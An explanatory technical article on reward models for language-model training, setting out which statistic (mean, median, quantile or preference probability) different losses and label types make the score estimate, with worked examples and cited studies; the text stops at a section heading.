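# What a reward model estimates under different training losses: mean, median, quantile or probability of preference

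## Reward models, losses and the statistic a loss picks out

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on judgements of response quality made by people or other AI systems, then use the score to improve a second system, usually a language model. The judgements rarely agree. If a hundred people rate the same answer out of ten, their ratings will vary, so the single score has to summarise them. It could be the mean, the median or a low quantile (the rating that, say, only a tenth of the ratings fall below). It could also be something that is not on the rating scale, such as the log-odds that a rater prefers this answer to another one. The training loss, the formula that measures how wrong a prediction is, largely determines which of these the score estimates.

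### From judgements to a score, and from the score to a trained system

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to produce responses that score well. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established this recipe around the time of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Newer recipes have many more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but developers still need a learned score for qualities they can't define with rules.

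A reward model is usually a language model that takes the prompt and response together as input, with a linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single score. The most common training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater chose. The model scores both responses, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the first score minus the second into a probability that the rater would choose the first. The loss, called logistic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The assumption that preference probabilities have this form is called the Bradley-Terry model.

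The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. This leaves the language model unchanged, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model. In the usual form, training looks for the model π that maximises

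E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response that π generates, r the reward model's score, and π_ref a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over responses that π generates, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose π has become ten times as likely as π_ref to produce a certain response. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 that response forfeits 0.23 of its score. A larger β keeps the model near its starting point, and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase the score. The penalty is heaviest on responses that the starting model would almost never have written, and those tend to be responses unlike anything the raters judged.

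Both methods assume that a higher score means a better response. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described the procedure as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what the designers want and what they get. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further raising the learned score (the proxy) lowers the quantity that the designers want to be high (the target). Lambert considers this problem unavoidable wherever the reward signal is itself a learned model. The choice of statistic is one of Schulman's approximations. Unlike most of the others, it cannot be corrected with more data, because even a perfect estimate of the median is the wrong quantity if the designers wanted the mean.

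### What training drives the score towards

Let Y be the label that a randomly drawn rater would give a single input, such as one prompt with one response. Y varies because raters have different tastes, may judge differently from day to day, and may have worked from different instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Because of hidden context, each input has a distribution of labels, but even a perfect network has to output one value.

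Write L(t, Y) for the loss when the model predicts t and the label turns out to be Y. Training pushes the prediction towards the value with the lowest expected loss,

t* = the t that minimises E[L(t, Y)]

and this value is the population minimiser. For squared loss it is the mean of Y, for absolute loss the median, and for quantile loss whichever quantile the developer has set. In this sense a loss picks out a statistic, that is, a single number that summarises a distribution.

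When a reward model is trained on ratings and can set every prediction freely, it minimises the total loss by minimising the loss for each response separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the argument in their proof for squared loss. The total loss is an average of terms, one for each response, and the prediction for a given response appears only in its own term.

Forecasters have long known about this effect, and it can be large. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset value and compared three forecasters who predicted it a day ahead. The statistician knew the process behind the values and always forecast the true mean, while the optimist always forecast 5 and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had by far the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist.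 On absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97.

These figures arise because the distribution of the asset value is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean, and absolute error favours forecasts near the median. When Gneiting added a fourth forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but reported the median, that forecaster's absolute error was 0.86. Under a third measure, the error relative to the forecast, the best forecast is 2.366 times the mean. The best forecasts for the same distribution therefore differ by a factor of about five, depending only on the loss. Gneiting advised that anyone requesting a forecast should either announce the loss in advance or name the statistic and then score the forecast with a loss that fits it. A reward model is never told which statistic to estimate, so its training loss has to specify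 it.

### Label, loss and link

A phrase such as "a Bradley-Terry reward model" covers three decisions that developers could make separately. The first is whether to collect ratings, marks of correct or incorrect, or choices between two responses as labels. The second is which loss to use. The third is which link to use, the statisticians' term for the function that turns scores into the prediction that the loss compares with the label.

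| Label | Loss | Link from score to prediction | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Squared | The score itself | Mean rating |
| Rating | Absolute | The score itself | Median rating |
| Correct or incorrect | Logistic | σ(score) | Log-odds that the response is correct |
| Choice between two responses | Logistic | σ(difference of scores) | Scores whose differences are log-odds of preference, if the Bradley-Terry model holds |

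What a reward model estimates depends on the label as well as the loss. Suppose a developer keeps the comparison data and the logistic link but replaces logistic loss with squared loss. The label in a comparison is 1 or 0, and the probability of an event is the mean of its 0-or-1 indicator, as Gneiting notes, so the probability of preference is still the population minimiser. A reward model trained on ratings with squared loss does estimate something different from one trained on comparisons with logistic loss, but much of that difference comes from what the raters were asked.

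Changing only the link has a milder effect, because a one-to-one transformation of a statistic carries the same information. Gneiting restates an old theorem that if a loss picks out a statistic, a suitably adjusted loss picks out the transformed statistic. This is why a network can output log-odds while the loss is computed from probabilities.

Lambert describes a confusion of this kind over outcome reward models, which predict whether an answer is correct. Some researchers used the same correctness labels but trained on pairs, matching each correct answer with an incorrect one to the same problem. The resulting score no longer estimated the probability that an answer was correct, only how it compared with other answers to that problem.

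With comparisons, the loss also no longer separates into one term per response, because each response occurs in many pairs and its score affects the loss on all of them. Three responses have three pairwise probabilities but only two independent score differences, so in general the scores cannot match every probability.

### Which statistics a loss can pick out

A statistic is elicitable if it is the unique population minimiser of some loss. The idea goes back to Kent Osband's work in 1985, and the term to a 2008 paper by Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham. Like Gneiting, they studied how to reward or compare forecasts, and the theory applies to machine learning because a training loss also compares forecasts. Means, quantiles and ratios of means are all elicitable. Many losses can have the same minimiser. Squared loss, for example, belongs to a family of losses that are all minimised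 by the mean.

Some statistics are not elicitable, meaning that no loss picks them out, and Osband found a simple test that rules out many of them. Suppose two groups of raters produce different distributions of labels, and the statistic has the same value t for both. If some loss picks out the statistic, then t minimises the expected loss in each group. When the groups are pooled, the expected loss is a weighted average of the two groups' expected losses, so t minimises it too. An elicitable statistic that has the same value for two distributions must therefore have that value for any mixture of them.

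The variance fails this test. If everyone in one group gives a response a 2 and everyone in another group gives it an 8, the variance within each group is 0, but mixing the groups half and half gives a variance of 9. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) uses the variance as its example of a statistic that fails this way. We can still compute the variance of a set of ratings, but, as *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (2024) points out, no loss can rank estimates of the variance alone. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) stresses that this result depends on which distributions are allowed. If every distribution had the same known mean, the variance would be the mean of the squared deviations from it, and squared loss on those squared deviations could rank the estimates.

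A reward model with a single output and a single loss therefore cannot directly estimate how much raters disagree, but a model with two outputs can. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, describe the standard method, which is to estimate the mean of the label and the mean of its square, each with its own loss, and subtract the square of the first from the second. For the mixed group above, these means are 5 and 34, so the variance is 34 − 25 = 9. A second output also helps with other statistics. The average of the outcomes beyond a chosen quantile is not elicitable alone, but Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that under mild conditions a loss exists for that average and the quantile together. A developer could therefore use two outputs to train a reward model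 to estimate the average verdict of the least satisfied tenth of raters.

### When the principle holds

The population minimiser is an ideal, and Siththaranjan and colleagues derive their results assuming unlimited data and a model that can represent any function from responses to scores. Real reward models meet neither condition. If each pair of responses gets only one judgement, the training data don't show the distribution of labels for any single pair, so the network has to pool evidence from similar pairs. With limited data it may also memorise individual judgements, which is why, according to Lambert, most developers go through the training set only once.

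When a model is not flexible enough to reach the right value everywhere, the loss also determines where the errors fall, so two losses with the same population minimiser can give different results. Hu and Kash study this problem. One of their examples fits a Poisson distribution, whose variance always equals its mean, to data that need not have that property. For the ratings split evenly between 2 and 8, a loss that counts only the mean gives a fit with mean and variance both 5, and a loss that counts only the mean of the squares gives about 5.35 for both. Neither variance is close to the true value of 9, and more data would not help. Large networks are much more flexible than a Poisson distribution, but requiring one score per response to account for every comparison is a restriction of the same kind, and a larger network does not remove it.

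The labels must also come from the distribution that the designers care about. A reward model estimates a statistic of the labels its raters gave, so if a company collects feedback from its mostly wealthy customers, a model trained to predict the mean learns the mean for those customers. The labelled responses matter as much as the raters, because best-of-n and reinforcement learning both favor responses with unusually high scores, and the more optimization they apply, the fewer labelled examples resemble the responses they find. The scores for those responses are extrapolations, and the loss gives little guarantee that they estimate the intended statistic.

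### Three responses to one prompt

A small example makes the differences between losses concrete. Siththaranjan and colleagues constructed it for one of their proofs. It has three responses to the same prompt, a, b and c, and a population of raters to whom they are worth different amounts. Response a is worth 10 to 60% of raters and nothing to the other 40%. Response b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the remaining 10%, all of whom are among those who get nothing from a. Response c is worth 2 to everyone. That makes three groups of raters:

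| Share of raters | Worth of a | Worth of b | Worth of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

We assume that the raters are honest and make no errors. They report the number in the table when asked for a rating, and choose the response that is worth more to them when asked to compare two. A rater's group is hidden context, so the reward model has to give each response one score for the whole population. Reward models trained with different losses rank the three responses differently.

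## Choosing the statistic and the kind of feedback

For the three responses in the example, four possible statistics come out as follows:

| Statistic | a | b | c | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean worth | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | a |
| Median worth | 10 | 3 | 2 | a |
| 5% quantile of worth | 0 | 1 | 2 | c |
| Average probability that raters prefer it to another response | 60% | 65% | 25% | b |

Each response ranks first on at least one row of the table, so designers have to decide what the score should mean before they pick a loss. That decision also affects which feedback they need, because comparisons alone do not give enough information to fill in every row.

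### Arguments for and against each statistic

Of the four statistics, only the mean always rises when a response becomes worth more to a user. The mean times the number of users is the total benefit, so it suits designers who want to make that total as large as possible.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of why this matters. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions, and asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. The majority benefit slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need to afford college.

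Suppose that 80% of students are well off and lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. The mean change is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2, so a score that estimated the mean would favour mentioning the grant. The median change is −1, and 80% of comparisons go against mentioning it. Even with a more representative sample of students, the median and the majority preference would still be against mentioning the grant as long as low-income students were a minority.

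The main objection to the mean is that it requires ratings to be comparable across people. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out the standard classification of how comparable people's utilities (numbers for how much outcomes are worth to them) are with one another. Ranking responses by their mean requires what economists call cardinal unit comparability. People's scales may have different zeros, but a one-point increase must represent the same gain in utility for everyone.

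Real raters don't use scales this way. Someone whose ratings run from 1 to 10 has far more influence on the mean than someone with equally strong views who stays between 6 and 8. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average of ratings therefore mixes differences in quality with differences in scale use. Even if raters differ only in how generous they are, the averages are distorted when each rater sees only some of the responses, because a generous rater raises the scores of whichever responses they happened to get. Developers can rescale every rater's scores to have the same spread, but this assumes that everyone's feelings vary by the same amount. In the Pell Grant case, rescaling could shrink the strong preferences that were the reason for using the mean.

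The median needs a weaker assumption than the mean: raters must use the same scale, but its points can be unevenly spaced. If the step from 8 to 9 means more than the step from 3 to 4, adjusting for the difference can change which response has the highest mean. It can't change which has the highest median, because stretching a scale without changing its order keeps the middle rating in the middle. Extreme ratings also have little effect on the median, which stays within the range of the other ratings as long as fewer than half the raters give extreme ones.

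The stretch must be the same for every rater, though. Suppose three raters give response X ratings of 2, 5 and 9, and all of them give response Y a 4. X has the higher median, at 5 against 4. Now suppose the second rater has the same opinions but scores lower than the others would, giving X a 3.5 instead of a 5 and Y a 3 instead of a 4. The medians become 3.5 for X and 4 for Y, so the order reverses even though nobody's opinion has changed.

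The objection to the median is that extreme reports may be true. Response a has a median of 10, and its median would still be 10 if the response were catastrophic for the 40% of raters who now get nothing from it. A score that estimates the median can therefore fail to reflect how a response affects almost half the population.

Ranking responses by a low quantile of their scores protects the people whom a response serves worst. Siththaranjan and colleagues found some support for this approach. They trained reward models on comparisons judged by either helpfulness or harmlessness, without telling the models which criterion applied, and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second model estimated a distribution of scores for each response,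 and ranking by the 1% quantile of that distribution put the harmful answer first for 13% of the prompts. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66% with this ranking, against 68% for the ordinary model. The disagreement in the training data was mostly between two sets of instructions, so the result is better evidence that a low quantile protects a neglected criterion than that it protects a neglected group of people.

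This protection can leave other raters much worse off. Response c has the best 5% quantile in the example, but 60% of raters get only 2 from it when they could have had 10 from a. Using a low quantile also lets a small group determine the choice, and its members may be people whom no response would satisfy or who clicked without reading. If 6% of raters carelessly give everything the lowest mark, the 5% quantile is the lowest mark for every response.

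A probability of preference doesn't depend on raters using a numerical scale in the same way, because they only have to choose which of two responses they like better. Each rater's choice counts as one vote, which some designers will see as fairer than letting people with stronger feelings count for more. But these choices don't record how strong a preference is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements that almost every rater would prefer: correcting an obvious spelling mistake, and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Both win nearly 100% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally important.

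### What comparisons cannot identify

Comparisons are easy to make, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the mean from them, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two responses, a and b, and two possible worlds. Response a is worth 0 to everyone in both worlds.

| | Worth of b to half the raters | Worth of b to the other half | Mean worth of b | Share who prefer b to a |
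|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Second world | +1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

A training method that uses only comparisons receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to produce the same scores. If it scores b above a, it is wrong in the second world; otherwise, it is wrong in the first. The theorem therefore rules out using comparisons to recover the order of the means, let alone their values.

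The example of the stingy rater above shows that the median has the same problem. That rater and the rater who gave X a 9 both preferred X to Y before and after the change of scale, so the comparisons stayed the same even though the order of the medians reversed. In general, stretching each rater's scale in a different way leaves the comparisons unchanged, so comparisons cannot identify any statistic that such stretching would change. To estimate a low quantile from comparisons, the distributional model in the jailbreak experiment relied on extra assumptions about how scores vary and how they produce choices.

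The theorem is a worst-case result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, except for some unusual distributions, comparisons recover the order of the means if disagreement takes the same form for every response. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because people disagree much more about the grant than about most other content.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a related theorem that doesn't involve disagreement between people. They consider a single developer choosing between two language models. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins on two prompts out of three, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, A is far better. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't show how much one prompt matters relative to another. Training involves trade-offs of this kind because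 language models have limited capacity and the KL penalty limits how far they can change. In one training run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the average loss fell, but 27% of the validation examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

To remedy this, they measured intensity directly by showing people two responses and asking how much each person would pay to get one instead of the other. They then fitted differences in score to these amounts with squared loss, which keeps the pairwise format but estimates a mean difference in worth. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labelers, who reported informally that each answer took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. On held-out examples, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts contain information that choices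 lack, although a model trained on one kind of label has an obvious advantage in predicting it. The payments were hypothetical, and the method divides each labeler's amounts by that labeler's own spread, which brings back the assumption that everyone's feelings vary equally.

### Ratings and comparisons in practice

Most developers collect comparisons, even though ratings contain more information and can be turned into comparisons by checking which is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether converted ratings are as accurate as direct comparisons. They used seven tasks, with 100 people recruited online for each, and randomly assigned people to give numbers or to compare pairs. Direct comparisons had lower error on all seven tasks and took less time, so people evidently don't compare two things by first giving each a number.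 For distances between cities, the error was 17% with direct comparisons and 46% with converted estimates, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds.

The differences were smaller for the two tasks without a correct answer, which are closest to judging a chatbot. When people judged advertising taglines, their direct comparisons disagreed 29% of the time and their converted ratings disagreed 31% of the time. When they judged the relevance of search results, the figures were 22% and 27%. A comparison also gives only one bit of information, so Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise in both kinds of feedback on a small sample before choosing.

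In a more recent study, Zhao and colleagues asked 15 experts, five for each of three categories, to both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of category and aesthetic quality. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the researchers report that the advantage remained when they equalised the numbers. However, the comparisons only placed the paintings on a scale with arbitrary units. To get scores on a five-point scale, the researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and used the comparisons to order the rest.

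Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, did something similar for chatbot responses. Annotators rated two responses on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The stated preferences had a 0.90 correlation with the differences in helpfulness ratings, but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time. Neither kind of feedback was clearly better for training. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the best model trained on ratings got 93.0% and the best model trained only on preferences got 92.7%.

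Agreement on these preferences was initially moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread or evenly balanced preferences. This raised agreement to 0.878, above the 0.791 for helpfulness ratings. Such filtering is reasonable if disagreement is mostly error. If disagreement reflects real differences between people, filtering removes the cases in which the choice of statistic matters, and a low quantile of the remaining data no longer describes the least satisfied people.

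Estimating a probability of preference also takes more labels than developers usually collect. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of people who would have to judge a single pair to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points. If raters are evenly split, it takes 97 labels for 95% confidence and 34 for 75%. Most public datasets have only one label per pair.

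### What people compare when they compare behaviour

Developers can learn about the score from a comparison only if they know what the rater was comparing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people judge short segments of behaviour, such as a few moves in a game, by regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Most earlier research assumed that people prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards.

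"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" illustrates the difference between summed reward and regret with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the scrape is penalised and the crash hasn't happened yet. The second has the lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it. In a simple grid world, the regret model predicted human comparisons better than the summed-reward model did, and led to behaviour that fitted people's preferences better. The paper also proves that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, which comparisons based on summed reward don't guarantee.

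The two models give the same predictions when both segments start in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to a single prompt roughly meet these conditions, so the distinction matters less for ordinary chatbot comparisons than when raters judge part of an unfinished task. In that case, a score fitted as summed reward may include how promising the situation looked when the segment ended.

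### Incentives to misreport

So far we have assumed that raters are honest, but those who care about the trained system may have reason to exaggerate. Suppose nine raters give a response an average of 5 and a tenth thinks it deserves a 7. An honest report makes the mean 5.2, while reporting a 10 makes it 5.5, which is closer to what the tenth rater wants. If the score is instead a median of 5, the same exaggeration doesn't change it, because a 7 is already above the median. Under a median, a rater who wants the score to be as close as possible to their own opinion can never do better than by reporting honestly.

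This protection weakens if raters care about which response wins. Suppose someone wants a response to win but would honestly rate it 6, below its median of 7. They can raise the median by reporting a 10 instead. However, one person can move the median only as far as the next report, while their effect on a mean is limited only by the ends of the scale.

Raters can use a different strategy with comparisons. As a later section explains, logistic loss on comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability in the last row of the first table. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward dishonesty. In the example, 60% of raters get 10 from a, but b wins with a Borda count of 65% to a's 60%. If more than a sixth of these raters falsely claim to prefer c to b, b's count falls below 60% and a wins.

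No rule avoids the problem entirely. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classical result in voting theory. In their version, a rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. They deduce that any training method with this property can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare when there are k labelers. Methods without it can do even worse. In their analysis of a method that maximises average welfare, a single labeler who exaggerates can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. A method that maximises the welfare of the worst-off labeler, an extreme version of the low quantile, can also be manipulated.

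Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on the median. Their method estimates each labeler's preferences as a set of weights on features of the responses, then takes the median of each weight across labelers. It chooses the system that does best under a cautious estimate of welfare. If the system can vary each feature independently, labelers have little to gain by lying, and the result approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. Developers have to record who made each comparison and collect enough comparisons from every labeler to estimate that person's preferences.

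## Training on ratings with squared, absolute and quantile loss

A sufficiently flexible reward model trained on ratings can fit each response separately, so a short calculus derivation gives the statistic that each loss estimates. As before, t is the score the model gives to a response, and Y is the rating given by a randomly drawn rater.

### How ratings pull on a score

The derivative of the expected squared loss E[(t − Y)²] with respect to t is 2(t − E[Y]). It is negative when t is below the mean rating and positive when t is above it, so the loss is lowest at the mean.

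In effect, each rating pulls the score towards itself. Under squared loss, the pull is proportional to the distance between the rating and the score, and the pulls cancel at the mean. Under absolute loss, every rating pulls equally hard, however far away it is, so the score settles at the median, where there are as many ratings above it as below.

Under quantile loss, ratings above the score pull with a different strength from ratings below it. At level τ, a number between 0 and 1, the loss is τ(Y − t) for a rating above the score and (1 − τ)(t − Y) for a rating below it. Raising t slightly saves τ for each rating above and costs 1 − τ for each rating below. The two balance when

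τ · P(Y > t) = (1 − τ) · P(Y < t)

If no rating equals t, then P(Y > t) = 1 − P(Y < t), and the condition simplifies to P(Y < t) = τ, so t is the τ-quantile. At τ = 1/2, ratings above and below t have equal weight, and t is the median. At τ = 0.25, a rating below t has three times the weight of one above it, so a quarter of the ratings fall below t.

Real ratings cluster on a few values, so the pulls from ratings above and below t may never balance exactly. In the running example, response a gets a 10 from 60% of raters and a 0 from 40%. For any t between 0 and 10, raising t by one unit under the median's loss reduces the loss by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the score rises to 10. At τ = 0.25, the reduction is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the addition is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, so the score falls to 0. The lower quartiles of a, b and c are 0, 3 and 2, which puts b first, whereas c came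 first at the 5% level.

The median of a also depends on whether more than half of raters love it. If only 45% do, its mean falls from 6 to 4.5, still well above the means of b (2.8) and c (2), but its median falls from 10 to 0. Squared loss would still rank a first, while absolute loss would now rank it last.

### Huber loss and expectiles

Some losses pick out statistics between these. Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is quadratic for errors up to a chosen cap δ and linear beyond it:

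½(t − Y)² if |t − Y| ≤ δ, and δ|t − Y| − ½δ² otherwise

The pull of a rating therefore grows with its distance until the distance reaches δ, then stays constant. These pulls balance at a point that Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the Huber mean. He proves that it approaches the median as δ shrinks to zero and the mean as δ grows. With δ = 3, the Huber mean of response a is 8. The ratings of 10 are 2 away, so their total pull is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The ratings of 0 are 8 away but pull as if they were 3 away, so their total pull is also 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

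The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart works, uses Huber loss to score temperature forecasts. A team there first wrote down which errors it preferred. It preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, but the second set has the lower average absolute loss, 0.8 against 1. It also preferred errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C, but the second pair has the lower average squared loss, 40 against 40.5. Huber loss with a cap of 3°C matches both preferences. Developers of reward models could choose a cap in the same way.

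The cap in Huber loss is in the units of the ratings, so rescaling the ratings without rescaling the cap can change which statistic the reward model estimates. If ratings run from 0 to 1, no error exceeds 1, and Huber loss with a cap of 1 estimates the mean. If the same ratings run from 0 to 100, a cap of 1 gives something close to the median. Huber loss and its cap determine which statistic the model estimates even when a developer chooses the loss only to make training more stable.

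Expectiles are to the mean what quantiles are to the median. The loss multiplies the squared error by τ for ratings above the score and by 1 − τ for ratings below it. The minimiser, the τ-expectile, satisfies

τ · E[max(Y − t, 0)] = (1 − τ) · E[max(t − Y, 0)]

and at τ = 1/2 it is the mean. A quantile depends on how many ratings are on each side of the score, whereas an expectile also depends on how far away they are. For response a, the 25% expectile solves 0.25 × 0.6 × (10 − t) = 0.75 × 0.4 × t, which gives 3.33. The table shows what each loss would estimate for the three responses, including the version of a that only 45% of raters love.

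| Statistic | a, loved by 60% | a, loved by 45% | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Huber mean, cap 3 | 8 | 2.45 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Median | 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 25% expectile | 3.33 | 2.14 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 25% quantile | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

With 60% support, a has the highest 25% expectile but the lowest 25% quantile. A designer who wants to give dissatisfied raters extra weight while still counting how much everyone else gains may therefore prefer an expectile. But an expectile, like the mean, requires the distances on the rating scale to be meaningful. With 45% support, b has a slightly higher Huber mean than a, but raising the cap above about 3.4 would put a back ahead.

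### Log-loss on ratings also gives the mean

Gneiting describes, under mild conditions, every loss whose expected value is minimized by predicting the mean or a quantile. The losses for the mean have the form φ(Y) − φ(t) − φ′(t)(Y − t), where φ is convex, and φ(t) = t² gives squared loss. Applying an increasing function to both the prediction and the label before computing quantile loss gives the losses for a quantile. This fits the earlier observation that stretching a rating scale doesn't change which response has the highest median.

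One useful member of the mean's family is log-loss, which has the same formula as logistic loss but accepts labels between 0 and 1. For ratings rescaled to that range, it is

−Y log t − (1 − Y) log(1 − t)

and its expected derivative is (t − E[Y]) / (t(1 − t)), which is zero at the mean. A developer who switches from squared loss to log-loss on the same ratings is therefore still estimating the mean rating, and the score does not become a probability of preference. The denominator does change how strongly errors count. An error of a given size pulls about 25 times as hard when t is 0.99 as when it is 0.5.

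*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can matter when data are limited. For systems that predict each action's mean reward and take the action with the highest prediction, the reward lost through bad choices is at most the sum of two average absolute errors, one for the actions the system takes and one for the best actions. These are errors in the estimated means, so the result doesn't support training with absolute loss, which measures distance from individual labels and leads to the median. The researchers warn that choosing actions by their medians is typically suboptimal.

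They prove that squared loss can do badly when the best achievable reward is close to the maximum. In their construction with 100 examples, 99 share a common input whose label is always 0.995. The other has a rare input whose label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and this time it is 0. Training can choose between the correct function, which predicts 0.995 and 0.5, and a wrong one, which predicts about 0.962 and 0. The wrong function has a total squared loss of 0.11, all from the common input, while the correct one has 0.25, all from the rare input, so training with squared loss selects the wrong function. Under log-loss, the wrong function's total loss is about 2.3 higher than the correct one's on the common input and only 0.69 lower on the rare one, so training selects the correct function.

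With unlimited data, both losses would find the correct function. Ayoub and colleagues also compared them on a simulated task, balancing an inverted pendulum using data from random actions. With a simpler set of input features, log-loss led to fewer failures than squared loss. With a richer set, the two performed similarly, although log-loss learned faster. The experiment didn't involve human ratings or a language model, so it is only a reason to try log-loss on a reward model.

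### Data preparation that changes the statistic

Developers often process ratings before training, which can change what the model estimates even if the loss stays the same. Suppose a developer averages three ratings for each response and trains with absolute loss, expecting the score to be the median rating. For response a, the average of three ratings is 0, 3.33, 6.67 or 10, with probabilities of 6%, 29%, 43% and 22%. The median of these averages is 6.67, while the median of the individual ratings is 10. Averaging also raises the lower quartile from 0 to 3.33. As more ratings go into each average, every quantile moves towards the mean of 6. To estimate a quantile of the raters, developers need to keep each rating as a separate training example.

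Averaging the ratings of a response leaves their mean unchanged, but discarding some of them can change it. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of chatbot responses on a scale from 0 to 4. Three annotators rated each response, and two more were added if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. *HelpSteer2* then kept the three ratings that agreed most. If the five ratings are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, this step lowers the mean from 0.8 to 0.

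Under this rule, whenever the first three raters disagree about response a, two more join, and the three ratings that agree belong to the majority of the five. If 60% of the population loves a, the majority of five raters loves it 68% of the time, so the mean label rises from 6 to 6.8. If 45% love it, the mean label falls from 4.5 to 4.1. In both cases, the rule moves the score learned with squared loss from the mean towards the median.

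Wang, Dong and colleagues also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which the remaining ratings differed by more than 2 points. In total, filtering excluded about half of all annotations. The researchers recognised that some disagreement comes from personal preference, and chose the 2-point threshold as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise. An auditor who sees only the final dataset can't tell how much genuine disagreement the filtering removed along with the noise.

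Coarse scales cause a different problem for the median. If 51% of raters give a response a 4 and the rest give it a 3, its median is 4. If the share falls to 49%, the median drops by a full point, while the mean changes by only 0.02. But if the share rises to 95%, the median stays at 4. In HelpSteer2 the average rating for coherence is 3.64 out of 4, so the median is probably 4 for most responses. A model trained on those ratings with absolute loss would tend to give these responses nearly the same score, and best-of-n would then choose between them largely on errors in the fit.

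### Predicting the whole distribution

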